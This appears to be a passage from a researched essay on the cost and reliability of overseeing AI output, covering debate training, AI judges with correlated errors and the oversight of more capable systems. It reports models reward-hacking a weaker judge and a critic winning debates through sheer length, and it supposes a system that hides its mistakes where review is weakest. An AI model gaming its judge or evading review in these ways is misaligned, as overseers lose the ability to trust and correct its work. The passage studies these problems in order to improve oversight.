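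Checking every output can take far more human time than judging the debates used to train a model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 debates, each with five human judgments of two minutes. Those judgments take about 16,700 hours in total, or 0.06 seconds per output if the model then produces a billion outputs. Having people check each of those outputs for ten minutes would take about 167 million hours, a year's work for roughly 85,000 full-time workers.

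Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind with a weaker AI model as the judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when the judge accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on the true answers.

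The critic also learned to exploit the judge in early runs, winning almost every debate by writing at great length until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. A limit like that would also help human judges, who can read 150 words in about 40 seconds, but it leaves the critic less room to explain a complicated flaw.

Supervising only the training makes sense where people can tolerate some mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on a low-stakes setting, the use of AI for research inside a company, where a few errors do little harm. A hospital whose clinicians must sign every note can't supervise only the training. Training with debate might improve the notes, and a critic might point each clinician to the sentence most likely to be wrong, but twice as many notes would still take twice as many clinician hours.

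A firm can compromise by having people judge only the outputs on which two models disagree. If the models disagree on 5% of a million outputs and each disagreement takes a minute to judge, people spend about 830 hours. At ten million outputs, the disagreement rate has to fall to 0.5% to keep the hours the same.

### Cheaper machine checks with shared mistakes

Machine checking is quickly getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an 18-cent fact check would cost 1.4 cents after a year and a tenth of a cent after two. A clerk's 5-second check costs about 3 cents at $20 an hour and won't get cheaper.

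The same trend makes output cheaper. A firm that keeps its budget for generating text constant could produce 13 times as much after a year at the same quality. To keep total human checking time constant, it would then have to cut the time spent on each output by 92%. Cheaper machine checks help only if they can replace that human time.

This is where shared errors limit the gain. If n AI judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

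n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges provide only two effective votes. By this formula, that happens when the correlation between judges is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 2.3 effective votes, so the extra votes bought after a 13-fold fall in price would add hardly any information.

Changing the type of judge may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families under the same prompt did not make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a cheap specialised judge was confidently wrong, and in 82 of them the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. In some of these cases, the human label may have been wrong and the models right, but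 a firm could find that out only by having a person check again.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, when AI checks AI, the measured cost of verification falls with the price of computing, but hidden errors grow because the checker has the same blind spots. They assume that this increase in errors is large. Evidence from document processing suggests a more mixed result, since adding a second model let OCBC's system accept more fields at the same error target.

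Cheap computing helps most with checks that don't depend on a model's assessment, such as compiling code and running software tests. Lower prices let a firm run far more of these checks, but people still have to decide what to test.

### Systems more capable than their overseers

In document processing, software and medicine, someone can usually establish the right answer. A clerk can read the invoice, a developer can reproduce the crash, and a biopsy or later diagnosis can reveal a missed cancer. Studies in these fields can therefore measure how long checking takes, how often people miss errors they could recognise, and whether software can identify the outputs most worth checking.

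Those measurements probably make overseeing more capable systems look easier than it will be. Physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, although the subject was within their expertise. A reviewer who doesn't understand the subject is unlikely to do better without help. This difficulty is already appearing in software, where an OpenAI researcher needed an hour to find that the company's code reviewer was right about her own code. If a system's work gets harder to understand, checking each output will take longer unless better tools make up for it.

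The three sectors provide almost no evidence about a system that tries to evade oversight. An invoice reader misreads fields by accident, whether or not a clerk will check them. A more capable system that had learned to pass review might make its mistakes where checking is weakest, and a confidence threshold based on earlier, accidental errors would then understate the risk. A random audit is more reliable because the system can't predict which outputs the auditor will select, but the auditor still has to recognise the error.

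Researchers can imitate part of the problem by giving non-experts questions that experts have already answered, as Carro and colleagues did. This tests whether debate can bring a judge closer to expert level, but not whether it can take the judge beyond that level, because researchers need the right answer to score the judge. A proof checker can settle some questions that experts can't answer, and later events can settle others. If an AI system recommends a policy whose effects take ten years to appear, people will have to decide whether to approve it long before anyone can measure whether their oversight worked.
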